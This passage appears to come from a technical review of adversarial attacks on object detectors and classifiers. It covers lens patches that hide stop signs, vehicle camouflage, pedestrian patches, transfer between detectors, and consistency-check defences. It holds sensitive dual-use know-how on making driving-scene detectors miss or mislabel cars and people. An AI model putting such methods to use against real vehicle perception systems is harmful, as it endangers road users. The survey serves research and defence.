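Balancing strengthened the attack on most vehicle classes in Pascal VOC. Average precision under attack fell from 1.1% to 0.1% for buses and from 9.2% to 0.1% for bicycles, but rose from 1.0% to 9.2% for cars. Chen and colleagues suggest that the attack fails on cars because of how SSD handles large objects. The balancing itself may instead be responsible, since car and person are both very common classes in Pascal VOC and lose weight when every class counts equally. Person was the only other class on which the balanced attack did worse.

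The 9.2% may also exaggerate how many cars the detector still found. Pascal VOC's older scoring method averages precision at eleven levels of recall. If the detector's most confident car detection is correct, that alone can produce a score of one eleventh, or 9.1%, even if the detector misses nearly every other car.

Chen and colleagues call their perturbation universal in the sense that it covers all the objects in one image. Like the category-wise attack, it must be recomputed for each image and has no term that protects any class.

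### A sticker on the camera lens

A pattern on the camera lens appears in every frame, so it has to be universal. *The Translucent Patch* (Zolfi, Kravchik and colleagues, 2021) presents one designed to hide stop signs from YOLOv5 while the detector still finds other objects. The patch consists of eight blurred, partly transparent ovals. The attackers had the detector's weights and optimised each oval's position, size, shape and colour.

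The loss has four terms. The largest, weighted 0.74, is the detector's confidence in the stop sign. A second term, weighted 0.15, rewards boxes that miss the sign's true position. The protective term, weighted 0.1, measures how much the patch changes the detector's confidence in the other classes in the image. The last, weighted 0.01, favours colours that a printer can reproduce.

Zolfi and colleagues optimised the patch on two street-scene datasets and tested it on a third. In the digital test, they blended the patch into the images. In the physical test, they put the printed patch on a webcam's lens and filmed driving videos playing on a computer screen. The other classes were person, bicycle, car, bus, truck, traffic light and fire hydrant.

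| Test and measure | Patch | Stop signs | Other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital, average precision | none | 95.17% | 100% |
| Digital, average precision | optimised | 52.7% | 82.69% |
| Physical, share of objects missed | random | 20.57% | 19.27% |
| Physical, share of objects missed | optimised | 42.27% | 21.54% |

In the digital test, the score fell by 42.47 percentage points, or about 45% of its original value. In the physical test, the detector missed 42.27% of the stop signs with the patch that it had found without one. This is a different measure, although the paper's introduction presents both numbers as falls in average precision. The 100% for other classes is also less impressive than it looks, because Zolfi and colleagues used YOLOv5's own detections on clean images as the correct answers.

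The most useful comparison is with the random patch, which had the same number of ovals but with random positions, shapes and colours. In the physical test, it made the detector miss about a fifth of all objects. Optimisation added 21.7 points to the share of stop signs missed but only 2.3 points to the share of other objects missed, so most of the harm to other classes came from having ovals on the lens at all. In the digital test, however, the other classes' average precision was about 10 points lower under the optimised patch than under the random one.

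Stronger patches were less selective. With three ovals, average precision was 91.15% for stop signs and 95.44% for the other classes. With fifteen, it fell to 47.9% and 72.49%, respectively.

Some of the selectivity may come from where the ovals sit in the frame. Stop signs usually stand at the roadside, so ovals over that part of the frame would cover more signs than cars even if the ovals' colours had no special effect. Moving the optimised ovals to random positions would test this. If location matters, a lens patch against vehicles would be harder to make selective, because cars and trucks appear across much of the frame and often close to pedestrians.

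### Which attacks covered a group

| Attack | Model type | One perturbation covers | Classes attacked | Protects other classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | classifiers | many images | one at a time | no |
| Zhang and colleagues | classifiers | many images | related groups and arbitrary sets | yes |
| Xie and colleagues | CenterNet | one image | all detected classes | no |
| Chen and colleagues | SSD | one image | all classes present | no |
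| Zolfi and colleagues | YOLOv5 | all frames from one camera | stop sign | yes |

Only the classifier attack by Zhang and colleagues targeted groups of related classes and protected the rest. The lens patch shows that a loss term that protects other classes can also work in a detector, but it targeted a single class with no close relative among the seven others. Its loss could be extended to vehicles by summing the confidences of car, bus and truck, using Chen and colleagues' averaging to keep cars from dominating.

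### Why a truck should be harder to spare than a pedestrian

The linear example from the third section shows the difficulty. Its three features measure wheels, a cargo bed and legs. The car score is 4 × wheels, the truck score is 4 × wheels + 2 × cargo bed − 1, and the person score is 3 × legs. Suppose a detector reports an object only if the object's highest score is above 1. An attacker wants one fixed perturbation that hides cars but not trucks or people. The natural choice is to lower the wheels feature in every image.

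| Object | Features | Clean result | Wheels lowered by 0.8 | Wheels lowered by 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | (1, 0.2, 0) | car, 4.0 | not detected | not detected |
| Car with prominent wheels | (1.5, 0.2, 0) | car, 6.0 | car, 2.8 | not detected |
| Truck | (1, 1, 0) | truck, 5.0 | truck, 1.8 | not detected |
| Person | (0, 0, 1) | person, 3.0 | person, 3.0 | person, 3.0 |

The weaker perturbation hides only one of the two cars, and the detector still finds the truck. The stronger one hides both cars and the truck. The detector finds the person in both cases because the person score doesn't depend on wheels.

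No other fixed perturbation would solve the problem in this model. The car with prominent wheels has a truck score of 5.4, higher than the real truck's 5.0. A fixed perturbation changes both truck scores by the same amount, so any that lowers the car's below 1 also lowers the truck's below 1. A perturbation computed for each image could change the two scores by different amounts.

The difficulty disappears if the attacker only needs the detector to confuse classes within the group. Raising the cargo-bed feature by 0.4 makes the detector label both cars as trucks, while the truck and the person keep their labels. A similar class is therefore hard to spare when the attack hides objects or changes their labels to classes outside the group, but can be easy to spare when the attack turns its targets into that class.

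Real networks aren't linear, so this has to be tested by experiment, with the damage to each spared class reported separately. Zhang and colleagues give only averages, which could hide a large effect on a few classes. When they attacked vehicles 1 on ResNet56, the other 95 classes lost 20.4 points on average. The average would be the same whether every class lost 20.4 points or the five classes in vehicles 2 each lost 60 and the remaining 90 each lost 18.2.

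One of their CIFAR-10 experiments comes closer to a test, because it spared only three classes. In the dataset's standard numbering, the attack targeted aeroplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog and frog, and spared horse, ship and truck. ResNet20's average accuracy fell from 90.8% to 9.5% on the targeted classes, but only from 93.6% to 88.9% on the spared ones. Even if the classifier got every horse and ship right after the attack, it must have got at least 66.8% of the trucks right.

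The perturbation left most trucks correctly labelled while it attacked automobiles, their closest relative in the dataset. This doesn't contradict the linear example, because the loss accepted any wrong label and many automobiles may have been relabelled as trucks. The average for the seven targets doesn't show how many automobiles kept their label. Repeating the experiment with a loss that treats an automobile labelled "truck" as a failed attack, and reporting each class separately, would show how much harder it is to spare trucks when the attack can't use their label.

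## Does an attack made on cars carry over to buses, other detectors and the road?

Patterns optimised only on cars also lower detection of trucks and buses, as expected if it is hard to hide cars without hiding trucks, but it isn't clear how much of the effect is specific to vehicles. An attack may also work on a detector whose weights the attacker never had. Small perturbations transfer best when the two detectors extract image features in a similar way. On the road, finely detailed perturbations stop working beyond a short distance, while coarser or larger patterns can still hide a person or a car from some detectors.

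### From cars to buses and trucks

Suryanto and colleagues optimised their ACTIVE camouflage on five car models in a driving simulator, then applied it to trucks and buses. Many earlier methods tie a pattern to the surface map of one car, so it doesn't fit other vehicles. ACTIVE projects a repeating pattern onto the vehicle from three directions, which works for any shape. Across six detectors, it lowered detection of trucks and buses more than the rival patterns did. The paper shows the truck and bus results in a chart and gives exact figures only for cars.

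Suryanto and colleagues credit the result to their loss, which lowers the scores of all classes, not just car. But cars, trucks and buses all have wheels, windows and flat metal panels, so a pattern that disrupts those features on a car may also disrupt them on a bus, even if the loss involves only the car score. Unusual paint also makes vehicles harder to detect without any optimisation. In the same simulator, a random pattern cut YOLOv3's average precision on cars from 86.0% to 66.9%.

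An experiment on buses could separate these causes. The numbers below are invented.

| Paint on the bus | Buses detected |
|---|---|
| ordinary | 90% |
| random pattern | 75% |
| pattern optimised on cars, lowering only the car score | 45% |
| pattern optimised on cars, lowering every score | 30% |

Here, strange paint accounts for 15 points of the drop, a weakness that buses share with cars accounts for 30, and the all-class loss accounts for the remaining 15. On cars, Suryanto and colleagues found that their new loss lowered average precision by only about two points more than their older one. The difference could be larger on buses, because the detection of a real bus depends on its bus score. That score is already low for a car, and a loss that uses only the car score does nothing to lower it further.

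Covering part of an object can also cause much of the drop in detection by itself. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, measured how well Faster R-CNN detects people who carry a patch. Average precision was 78.7% without a patch, 45.9% with a plain grey one and 24.5% with one optimised on that detector. The grey patch therefore caused about 60% of the total drop. Pictures of a cat and a dog lowered average precision slightly less, to about 51%.

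Wu and colleagues also optimised separate patches for the bus and horse classes. When one class's patch is tested on another class, the right comparison is a grey patch of the same size, because the effect of covering part of the object could otherwise be mistaken for transfer.

Teli and Oh optimised a separate universal perturbation for each class, so their results don't measure transfer, but they do compare how hard each class is to hide. As the perturbation grew, Faster R-CNN kept detecting people the longest, followed by cars, traffic lights, trucks and stop signs. Cars and trucks would be next to each other in this ranking if related classes were about equally vulnerable, but traffic lights came between them.

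The number of training examples fits the ranking better.

| Class | Resistance rank | Training examples in COCO |
|---|---|---|
| person | 1 | 64,115 |
| car | 2 | 12,251 |
| traffic light | 3 | 4,139 |
| truck | 4 | 6,127 |
| stop sign | 5 | 1,734 |

Swapping truck and traffic light would make the two orders identical. A random order of five classes would come that close about one time in 24, so the match could be chance. The match is also much worse in the experiment with more rounds of optimisation, where truck came last. Teli and Oh left out buses, which have 3,952 training examples. If the number of examples matters, buses should be easier to hide than cars even though the two look alike.

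### From one detector to another

An attack can fail to transfer even between two implementations of the same detector. Winter and colleagues tested Chow and colleagues' TOG attack on two implementations of YOLOv3. The version designed to cause any kind of error reduced mAP from 78.7% to 1.9% on TOG's own implementation, but only from 75.8% to 59.5% on the other. The version that relabels each object with its most likely wrong class reduced mAP to 20.5% on TOG's implementation and 70.2% on the other. An attacker who knows the design but not the weights would gain little from this attack.

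Later attacks transfer better. OSFD, the any-error attack in Winter and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark, distorts the features inside a model. The table compares it with EBAD, a mislabelling attack, and gives the percentage of clean mAP that each detector lost. Brackets in the first column show which models the attacker had, and brackets in the header show each detector's backbone, which turns the image into features.

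| Attack | DETR (ResNet-50) | Mask R-CNN (Swin-T) | YOLOX (CSPNet) | DINO (Swin-L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD (YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN) | 53.9 | 17.1 | 12.1 | 4.5 |
| OSFD (YOLOv3) | 89.5 | 85.5 | 84.3 | 27.3 |
| OSFD (Faster R-CNN) | 93.4 | 77.6 | 70.2 | 15.4 |
| OSFD (Mask R-CNN) | 89.8 | 99.4, white-box | 76.1 | 40.2 |

Winter and colleagues' conclusion that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based detectors holds for DINO but not for DETR, another transformer, which lost about 90% of its mAP to every version of OSFD. DETR has the same ResNet-50 backbone as Faster R-CNN, and the version made on Faster R-CNN damaged it most. DINO's backbone is a large Swin transformer, and the most damaging attack on it was made on Mask R-CNN, which uses a smaller Swin.

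The backbone therefore seems to matter more than whether the detector is a transformer. But the backbone can't be the whole explanation, because a Swin backbone gave Mask R-CNN little protection from attacks made on YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN. DINO's size or training may also help. Winter and colleagues add that none of the attacks in their benchmark were made on DINO or YOLOX, which may make both look more robust than they are.

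The patches of Wu and colleagues fit the same explanation. They optimised one patch on each of two versions of Faster R-CNN, both with a ResNet-50 backbone. The first version's average precision was 20.9% with the patch made for the second version, lower than the 24.5% with the patch made for the first. It was 51.9% with a patch from earlier work on image classifiers, about the same as with the picture of a cat.

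For an attack on class groups, the kind of damage matters as well as the amount. The strongest OSFD attack on DINO reduced APloc, a score that ignores labels, by 43.4%, but the share of objects with a correctly labelled box fell by only 18.5%, from 96.9% to about 79%. Much of the harm probably came from false boxes, which don't help an attacker who wants to relabel a car.

### Attacks built for transformers

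DINO is far less robust when the attacker has its weights. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, introduced AFOG, a variant of PGD. At each step it updates both a perturbation and a map of the image, then multiplies them pixel by pixel. Updating the map strengthens the perturbation where changes do the most damage.

AFOG reduced DINO with the Swin-L backbone from 56.8% to 7.3% mAP on COCO, using ten steps and a bound of 8/255. These scores average over stricter overlap thresholds than the benchmark's, so they can't be compared with its scores. Five older attacks, built on substitute models with twice the bound, had left the same detector at 42.3% to 50.7%. DETA was the most resistant of the twelve transformers that Yahn and colleagues tested. It fell from 62.9% to 25.6%, and to 3.7% under a version of AFOG designed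 to make objects vanish.

AFOG loses most of its effect when the attacked images are resized, though. Winter and colleagues ran it on DETR with a larger bound, and mAP was 13.2% on attacked images kept at the size the attack used. Resizing those images to their original dimensions raised mAP to 66.6%, compared with 80.3% on clean images. AFOG therefore suits an attacker who controls the exact pixels that enter the detector, but not one who can only alter the camera's image before the system resizes it.

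*Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) attacked a different part of the model. In a detection transformer, the encoder divides the image features into positions, and attention weights determine how much information each position takes from others. DETR computes these weights by applying a softmax to raw scores. If a position on a car has raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three other positions, its weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

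The attack runs the detector on the clean image to find which positions lie inside detected boxes, then sets false target scores for them. One choice makes all the scores equal, so each weight in the example becomes 0.33 and the car position receives an unweighted average. Another reverses the order, so the weights become 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. PGD then changes the pixels to minimise the mean squared difference between the actual scores and the targets. The loss does not include boxes, labels or objectness.

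With the same bound and number of steps as AFOG, the equal-scores attack reduced DETR's mAP from 42.1% to 0.97%, and the reversed-scores attack reduced that of DINO with Swin-L from 56.8% to 1.44%. Random noise of the same size only reduced them to 39.9% and 56.2%, so the structure of the perturbation caused nearly all the damage. A version of DINO with over a billion parameters still fell from 62.1% to 11.6% under the equal-scores attack, so model size gave limited protection.

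These perturbations also transfer between transformers. Those made on DETR lowered the score of a DINO version with a ResNet-50 backbone from 49.2% to 12.2%, and those made on that DINO lowered DETR's from 42.1% to 12.4%. The two detectors compute attention differently but share a backbone design. DINO's resistance in the February benchmark is therefore not a general property of its architecture, although the benchmark used a different attack.

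An attacker could make this method target vehicles as a group by selecting only positions inside car, bus and truck boxes. But the loss has no term that would preserve pedestrian detections or control which labels the vehicles receive.

### Whole-vehicle patterns on unfamiliar detectors

The February benchmark covers faint perturbations and excludes patches and physical attacks. Suryanto and colleagues tested visible patterns on five cars they hadn't used in the optimisation. They had the weights of YOLOv3 but not of the other detectors. The table gives average precision for cars.

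| Detector | Ordinary paint | Random pattern | ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 86.0% | 66.9% | 22.6% |
| YOLOv7 | 92.5% | 85.7% | 41.6% |
| Dynamic R-CNN | 83.2% | 69.6% | 30.4% |
| Sparse R-CNN | 82.6% | 70.4% | 42.0% |
| Deformable DETR | 83.8% | 47.8% | 14.7% |
| PVT | 88.6% | 78.4% | 51.5% |

Deformable DETR and PVT both use transformers, and ACTIVE lowered detection on both. Deformable DETR had the lowest score in the table, but a random pattern alone had already cost it 36 points. Measured against the random pattern, ACTIVE's advantage was about 44 points on YOLOv3 and YOLOv7 and between 27 and 39 on the others. The optimised pattern thus kept more than half of its extra effect on every detector.

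These are flat measures, which ignore how classes are grouped. Suryanto and colleagues show example images in which an older pattern changes a car's label while ACTIVE leaves the car undetected, but they don't count how often each outcome occurs.

### When the labels are text prompts

An open-vocabulary detector has no fixed list of classes. The user types a prompt such as "car" or "vehicle", and the detector scores each box by comparing its image features with an encoding of the text. A researcher can therefore attack the match with "car" and then query the attacked image with "automobile", "truck", "vehicle" or "person", without retraining the detector.

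A simplified model shows what to expect. Let f be the box's feature vector and e the encoding of a prompt, scaled to length one, so that the score is f·e. The most efficient way to lower the "car" score is to move f directly away from the encoding of "car". If this lowers the "car" score by a, the score of any other prompt falls by

a · c

where c is the cosine between the two encodings. With a cosine of 0.8 between "car" and "vehicle", the "vehicle" score falls by 80% as much.

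To lower "car" and leave "vehicle" unchanged, the attacker has to move f at right angles to the encoding of "vehicle". The same drop in the "car" score then requires a move that is

1 / √(1 − c²)

times as long, or 1.67 times for a cosine of 0.8 and 2.3 times for 0.9. Closely related prompts should therefore be hard to separate, much as trucks were hard to spare in the linear example. Real perturbations can't move the features equally easily in every direction, so actual results may differ.

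Synonyms would provide a useful control. "Car" and "automobile" refer to the same objects, so if the detector still finds an attacked car when prompted with "automobile", the attack has disrupted the match with a word more than the detector's ability to recognize the object. The parent term "vehicle" would test the whole group. A box that scores highly for "vehicle" but not for "car" would be a within-group error, provided the detector scores cars, buses and trucks highly for "vehicle" on clean images.

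### From digital images to the road

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that physical attacks on detectors wouldn't matter for driving, because a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. They perturbed 100 digital pictures of stop signs to hide them from a YOLO detector, printed them on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were much smaller than real signs, these distances correspond to a few metres on the road. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

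| Printed sign | 0.5 m | 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| unmodified | 65% | 28% |
| one-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS attack | 34% | 33% |

The iterative attack more than halved the detection rate at 0.5 metres but had almost no effect at 1.5 metres. Lu and colleagues attribute this to fine detail in the patterns, which the camera can't resolve from further away. However, YOLO found only 28% of the unmodified signs at 1.5 metres, so the attack had few detections to prevent.

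Distance weakened their fine patterns but strengthened one of the coarser patterns that they made against a sign classifier and tested on 30 signs. With this pattern, made by the one-step attack, the detection rate at 1.5 metres was 7%, compared with 30% for unmodified signs. At 0.5 metres it was 47%, compared with 67%. None of the attacks simulated changes of distance or angle during optimisation, although later physical attacks do.

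Those later attacks haven't always done well in realistic tests either. *REAP* (2022) introduced a benchmark of 14,651 road-sign images from the Mapillary Vistas street-scene dataset. Its software adds a digital patch to each sign, matched to the camera angle and lighting. Existing attacks failed on most of the images, and success on simpler synthetic versions of the benchmark poorly predicted success on the realistic one. The benchmark covers only signs, but simulated results for vehicles can be just as misleading.

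Suryanto and colleagues found that FCA, an earlier camouflage that covers the whole car, worked much less well in a more realistic simulator than in the renderer used to optimise it. YOLOv3's average precision on cars was 52.1% in the original renderer and 92.3% in the simulator, close to the 99.6% for ordinary paint. They blame light reflections, which hid much of the pattern and which the older renderer couldn't reproduce. ACTIVE's scores in the same comparison were 1.3% and 7.3%.

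They also 3D-printed two Tesla Model 3 cars at one-tenth scale and covered one with the ACTIVE pattern. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 90.8% on the ordinary model to 8.8% on the camouflaged one. Among the detectors whose weights they hadn't used, EfficientDet-D2 fell from 96.3% to 26.3%, YOLOX-L from 96.3% to 40.4% and YOLOv7 from 95.0% to 48.8%. There was no third model in a random pattern, so the effect of the optimised design can't be separated from that of unusual paint. These figures also ignore how classes are grouped. Among the physical tests on vehicles described so far, only Hoory and colleagues' car-park recordings have a group success rate.

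Vehicle camouflage remains effective in newer work, at least in edited photographs such as those that Fang and colleagues tested in March 2026.

### Patches on pedestrians in driving scenes

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, argue that average precision exaggerates the danger of patches. A patch may make the detector replace one good box around a pedestrian with several small ones. None of these overlaps the true box enough to count as correct, so average precision drops to nearly zero even though the detector still detects something there.

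Their alternative counts an attack on an image as successful only if at least one pedestrian has no predicted box touching them. This is stricter than the usual rule for each person but more lenient for each image, because one missed pedestrian is enough. The definition doesn't mention the box's label, so taken literally, a car box touching the pedestrian also makes the attack fail. Applied to vehicles, the rule would be stricter than a group success rate, since a car labelled as a person would not count as a success.

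Cao and colleagues optimised patches on ordinary photographs of people, using one detector at a time. They added blank borders to some training images so that the people took up less of the frame, as pedestrians do in driving footage. Their loss takes the highest product of objectness, person score and overlap with the largest person in the image. The table gives the success rates of a patch optimised on YOLOv2, averaged over eight datasets that they hadn't used in training, seven of them driving datasets.

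| Detector | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 16.4% | 71.3% |
| YOLOv4 | 18.2% | 31.2% |
| YOLOv5 | 22.1% | 35.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 23.1% | 47.5% |
| SSD | 18.2% | 49.5% |

Most of the patch's advantage over a random one disappeared on YOLOv4 and YOLOv5, where it was only about 13 points, compared with 31 on SSD. SSD was the best model to optimise a patch on. A patch made on it succeeded on 66.0% of driving images, averaged over seven other detectors and the seven driving datasets.

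Cao and colleagues say that attacking another class only requires changing the target label. Replacing "person" with "car" would give a flat attack, one that ignores how classes are grouped. Like RAUCA, it would gain little more once the detector labelled a car as a truck.

They also tested the patch on a road. A person stood still with an A4 print of it on their chest while a car approached from 20 metres at about 7 km/h, and a phone inside the car recorded the view. YOLOv4-tiny, a small detector, missed the person for 2.3 continuous seconds, from a distance of just under four metres until the car reached them. It detected the same person reliably when they held a blank sheet. Patches from three earlier methods produced detection gaps of 0.17 to 0.40 seconds.

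At that speed, the approach takes about ten seconds. The longest gap was 2.3 seconds, so the detector must have found the person at some point while the car was further away. The stop-sign perturbations of 2017 lost their effect when the camera moved back by a metre, and this patch, too, produced a long gap only at close range.

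## Can an attack keep the whole scene plausible, and can consistency checks catch it?

A vehicle's software can compare a detector's label with other labels for the same object, the objects nearby and the way the object moves. An object labelled "car" but not "vehicle", a boat between two traffic lights or a pedestrian moving at 60 km/h suggests an error or an attack. Attackers can respond by choosing wrong labels that fit, or by changing several labels together. Consistency checks catch many of the attacks researchers have tried against them, including some adaptive ones, in which the attacker knows about the check and tries to evade it. Few of those tests measure within-group errors separately. A car labelled as a truck probably passes most of these checks, and a car that the detector misses altogether can pass them too.

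### When one label implies another

A multi-label classifier gives the whole image a separate yes or no for each label and draws no boxes. For a street photograph, it might output "vehicle", "car" and "person". If an attack removes "vehicle" but leaves "car", the labels are inconsistent, and a simple rule can flag them.

*Semantic-Aware Multi-Label Adversarial Attacks* (Mahmood and Elhamifar, 2024) presents an attack on such classifiers that avoids these contradictions. The attack arranges the labels in a tree based on WordNet, with general labels such as vehicle above specific ones such as car. When the attacker picks a label to remove, a search finds the smallest set of labels that must change with it. Going down the tree, the search adds every child label that is present, unless that child has another parent present. Going up, it adds the parent, unless the parent has another child present.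 The search ends when there are no more labels to add.

The table shows what this means for a street scene, with "vehicle" as the parent of "car" and "truck".

| Labels present | Label to remove | Labels the attack has to remove | Labels to preserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle, car, person | car | car, vehicle | person |
| vehicle, car, truck, person | car | car | vehicle, truck, person |
| vehicle, car, truck, person | vehicle | vehicle, car, truck | person |

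An attacker can keep the labels consistent with few changes if the wrong class is in the same group as the correct one. To change "car" to "truck", the attacker can leave "vehicle" alone because it still applies. To change "car" to "dog", the attacker also has to replace "vehicle" with "animal".

### Changing some labels and preserving the rest

Once the attacker has the set of labels to change, the perturbation has to change them without disturbing the others. The obvious method combines two losses, one that rises as the chosen labels change and one that penalises changes to the rest. Mahmood and Elhamifar found that the gradients of these two losses often point in nearly opposite directions. They suspect that the classifier has learned which labels tend to occur together, so lowering one label's score while holding a related label's score steady makes the two losses conflict.

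Their attack instead removes the part of the step that would affect the preserved labels. Let g_T be the gradient of the loss on the labels to change, and g_P the gradient of the loss on the labels to preserve. The attack takes the sign of the first, ν = sign(g_T), and computes

u = ν − g_P · (g_P·ν) / ‖g_P‖²

The result u is perpendicular to g_P, so a small step along it leaves the preserved labels' total loss unchanged. The attack then scales u so that its largest entry equals the bound ε, and repeats the calculation over many steps.

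In an invented example, an image has three pixel values, and the attacker wants to remove "car" and "vehicle" but keep "person". Here g_T = (2, 1, 4) and g_P = (3, 6, 0). Then ν = (1, 1, 1), g_P·ν = 9 and ‖g_P‖² = 45, so u = (1, 1, 1) − 0.2 × (3, 6, 0) = (0.4, −0.2, 1). The table compares one step of each method, with losses in multiples of ε.

| Method | Pixel changes | Rise in loss on car and vehicle | Rise in loss on person |
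|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the chosen labels only | (1, 1, 1) | 7 | 9 |
| Combine the two losses | (−1, −1, 1) | 1 | −9 |
| Project the gradient | (0.4, −0.2, 1) | 4.6 | 0 |

The first method damages "person" even more than its targets. The second mostly makes the classifier more certain about the person, which the attacker doesn't need. Projection keeps about two-thirds of the first method's effect on the targets and has no effect on "person". It also depends only on the direction of g_P, not its length. This matters when a classifier has thousands of labels to preserve, because their combined gradient can dominate the target gradient when the two are added.

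Projection keeps only the total loss steady, so when an attack has to preserve several labels, one could lose confidence while another gains it. The calculation is also accurate only for small steps.

Mahmood and Elhamifar tested the attack on three multi-label classifiers with a bound of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Pascal VOC, where they added 15 general labels to the usual 20, all three methods changed a single chosen label in at least 99% of images. The table gives the share of images in which the label changed and the output stayed consistent with the tree.

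| Method | ML-GCN | ASL | ML-Decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the chosen label only | 75.5% | 52.8% | 66.2% |
| Combine the two losses | 68.9% | 39.7% | 50.6% |
| Consistent set with projection | 99.4% | 98.8% | 96.2% |

Trying to preserve every other label made the output less consistent, because the attack kept "vehicle" after removing the only car. The gap was wider on NUS-WIDE, with 116 labels. For ML-GCN, the three figures were 43.5%, 27.4% and 95.8%.

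Most of the gain on Pascal VOC probably comes from choosing the right set of labels, not from the projection. Combining the losses without projection changed the chosen label almost every time, and on ML-GCN it disturbed 3.0% of unrelated labels, compared with 2.7% for the full method. Projection seems to matter more on OpenImages, which has 9,600 labels and where the combined-loss attack succeeded far less often as the number of chosen labels rose from one to five.

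The consistency score uses the same tree as the attack, so these results don't show that the output would pass a check based on other relations between labels. An ordinary detector also gives each box only one label, without a parent class to compare it with. Checking whether a label matches its parent would require a model that outputs both, or an open-vocabulary detector prompted with both "car" and "vehicle".

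### Does the label fit the other objects?

A detector's boxes can still conflict with each other. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) checks for such conflicts with a method called SCENE-BERT. It writes the detector's output as a sentence in which each word is an object's label plus its position on a three-by-three grid. It then hides one word at a time, and a language model trained on sentences from correctly annotated images predicts the hidden word from the others. The image's score is the lowest probability the model gives to any detected object, and a low score suggests an attack.

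In an invented street scene, the model might give a hidden object a probability of 0.50 of being a car, 0.20 a person, 0.12 a truck, 0.06 a bus and 0.001 a boat. With a threshold of 0.01, the check flags a car that an attack has relabelled as a boat, but accepts one relabelled as a truck or a bus. It also accepts one relabelled as a person, because people are common in streets. A label can therefore fit the scene but fall outside the car's group, so the check can miss one of the more worrying cross-group errors.

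Yin and colleagues tested the check on digital attacks against Faster R-CNN and YOLO, leaving out images with only one object. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it scores a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

| Dataset and detector | Wrong label | Hidden object | False object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, Faster R-CNN | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.88 |
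| Pascal VOC, YOLO | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| COCO, Faster R-CNN | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| COCO, YOLO | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

Hiding an object in a COCO image was almost undetectable. These images contain 7.7 objects on average, and the scene usually still makes sense without one of them. SCEME, an earlier check from the same group, reached 0.95 for hidden objects on Pascal VOC, but it uses features from inside Faster R-CNN and doesn't work with YOLO.

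The wrong-label scores average over all kinds of mistakes. When Yin and colleagues looked at individual cases, they found that SCENE-BERT could not detect errors that fit the context, such as a bus labelled as a car.

### Choosing labels for the whole scene

An attacker who wants a label that doesn't fit the scene can change the labels of the other objects to match it. *GLOW* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) automates this for detectors. Suppose the attacker wants a car to be labeled as a boat. GLOW searches annotated training images that contain a boat and scores each one by how well the boat overlaps the car and how closely the remaining boxes in the two images match in position and size. It then copies the labels from the best image to the matching objects in the street. If that image shows people and birds around the boat, those become the target labels for the other objects. Chow and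 colleagues' TOG attack then computes the perturbation.

An earlier context-aware transfer attack by Cai and colleagues (2022) also relabels the surrounding objects. According to Bao and colleagues, it takes into account which classes occur together and their sizes and distances relative to the attacked object, but not the layout of the whole scene.

Bao and colleagues compared the methods on 3,792 COCO images using Faster R-CNN. They limited the perturbation to 30 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, nearly four times the common limit of 8. An attack succeeds if the chosen object receives the target label and the result passes a co-occurrence check, which tests whether the labels normally appear together. A stricter measure adds a layout test, which compares the result with annotated scenes. "Near" and "far" describe how close the target label is in meaning to the objects already in the image.

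| Attack | Far label, co-occurrence | Far label, with layout | Near label, co-occurrence | Near label, with layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG on the chosen object only | 64% | 11% | 87% | 20% |
| Target label on every object | 89% | 18% | 91% | 18% |
| Cai and colleagues | 86% | 9% | 90% | 7% |
| GLOW | 85% | 20% | 89% | 21% |

Attacks that gave every object the same label passed the co-occurrence check most often, because the check flags only unlikely pairs of labels, and a street scene with ten objects all labeled "boat" has none. The layout test caught most attacks of every kind, including about three-quarters of GLOW's successful ones.

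The paper reports an average relative gain of about 30% for GLOW, but the gain over the best alternative in each COCO test was between 5% and 22%. The layout test also suits GLOW because GLOW copies its labels from annotated scenes. Human judgments are a more independent measure. On Pascal VOC, judges preferred GLOW's results to those of Cai and colleagues in 70% of comparisons in one setting and 58% in the other.

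GLOW had a larger advantage when the attacker named only a label and let the method choose the object. In this setting, it passed both the co-occurrence check and a test of the object's position in 64% to 69% of COCO images, compared with 45% to 55% for the best alternative. GLOW chooses the object using the same position score as the test, which accounts for some of this advantage.

The attacks mostly failed the stricter layout test when the attacker lacked the target's weights. Under that test, perturbations made on Faster R-CNN succeeded against DETR in at most 4% of COCO images. These detectors are old, and the newer DINO resisted a transferred mislabelling attack in Winter and colleagues' benchmark, though that attack used a smaller perturbation.

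Near labels were easier to reach, as Filus and Cruz-Duarte found for classifiers. But nearness here is averaged over everything in the image, so a near label may not belong to the attacked object's group. An attacker who only wants to turn a car into a truck hardly needs GLOW, because a truck already fits in most street scenes.

### Does the label fit the motion?

People and cars can plausibly appear in the same street, but they move differently. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) uses this difference in a check called PercepGuard. A recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, predicts an object's class from the position, height and width of its box, not from the pixels, over several video frames (five are enough). PercepGuard raises an alarm if this prediction differs from the detector's label.

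Man and colleagues tested it on YOLOv3 with patches that make the detector label a car as a person. On BDD100K, the network received only the box sequences. On a second dataset, from the Carla driving simulator, it also received the vehicle's own speed and the object's relative speed. The adaptive attacks optimise the patch to change the boxes as well as the label, for example by making a car's wide box tall and narrow.

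| Test | Cars labelled as a person | Share of those detected |
|---|---|---|
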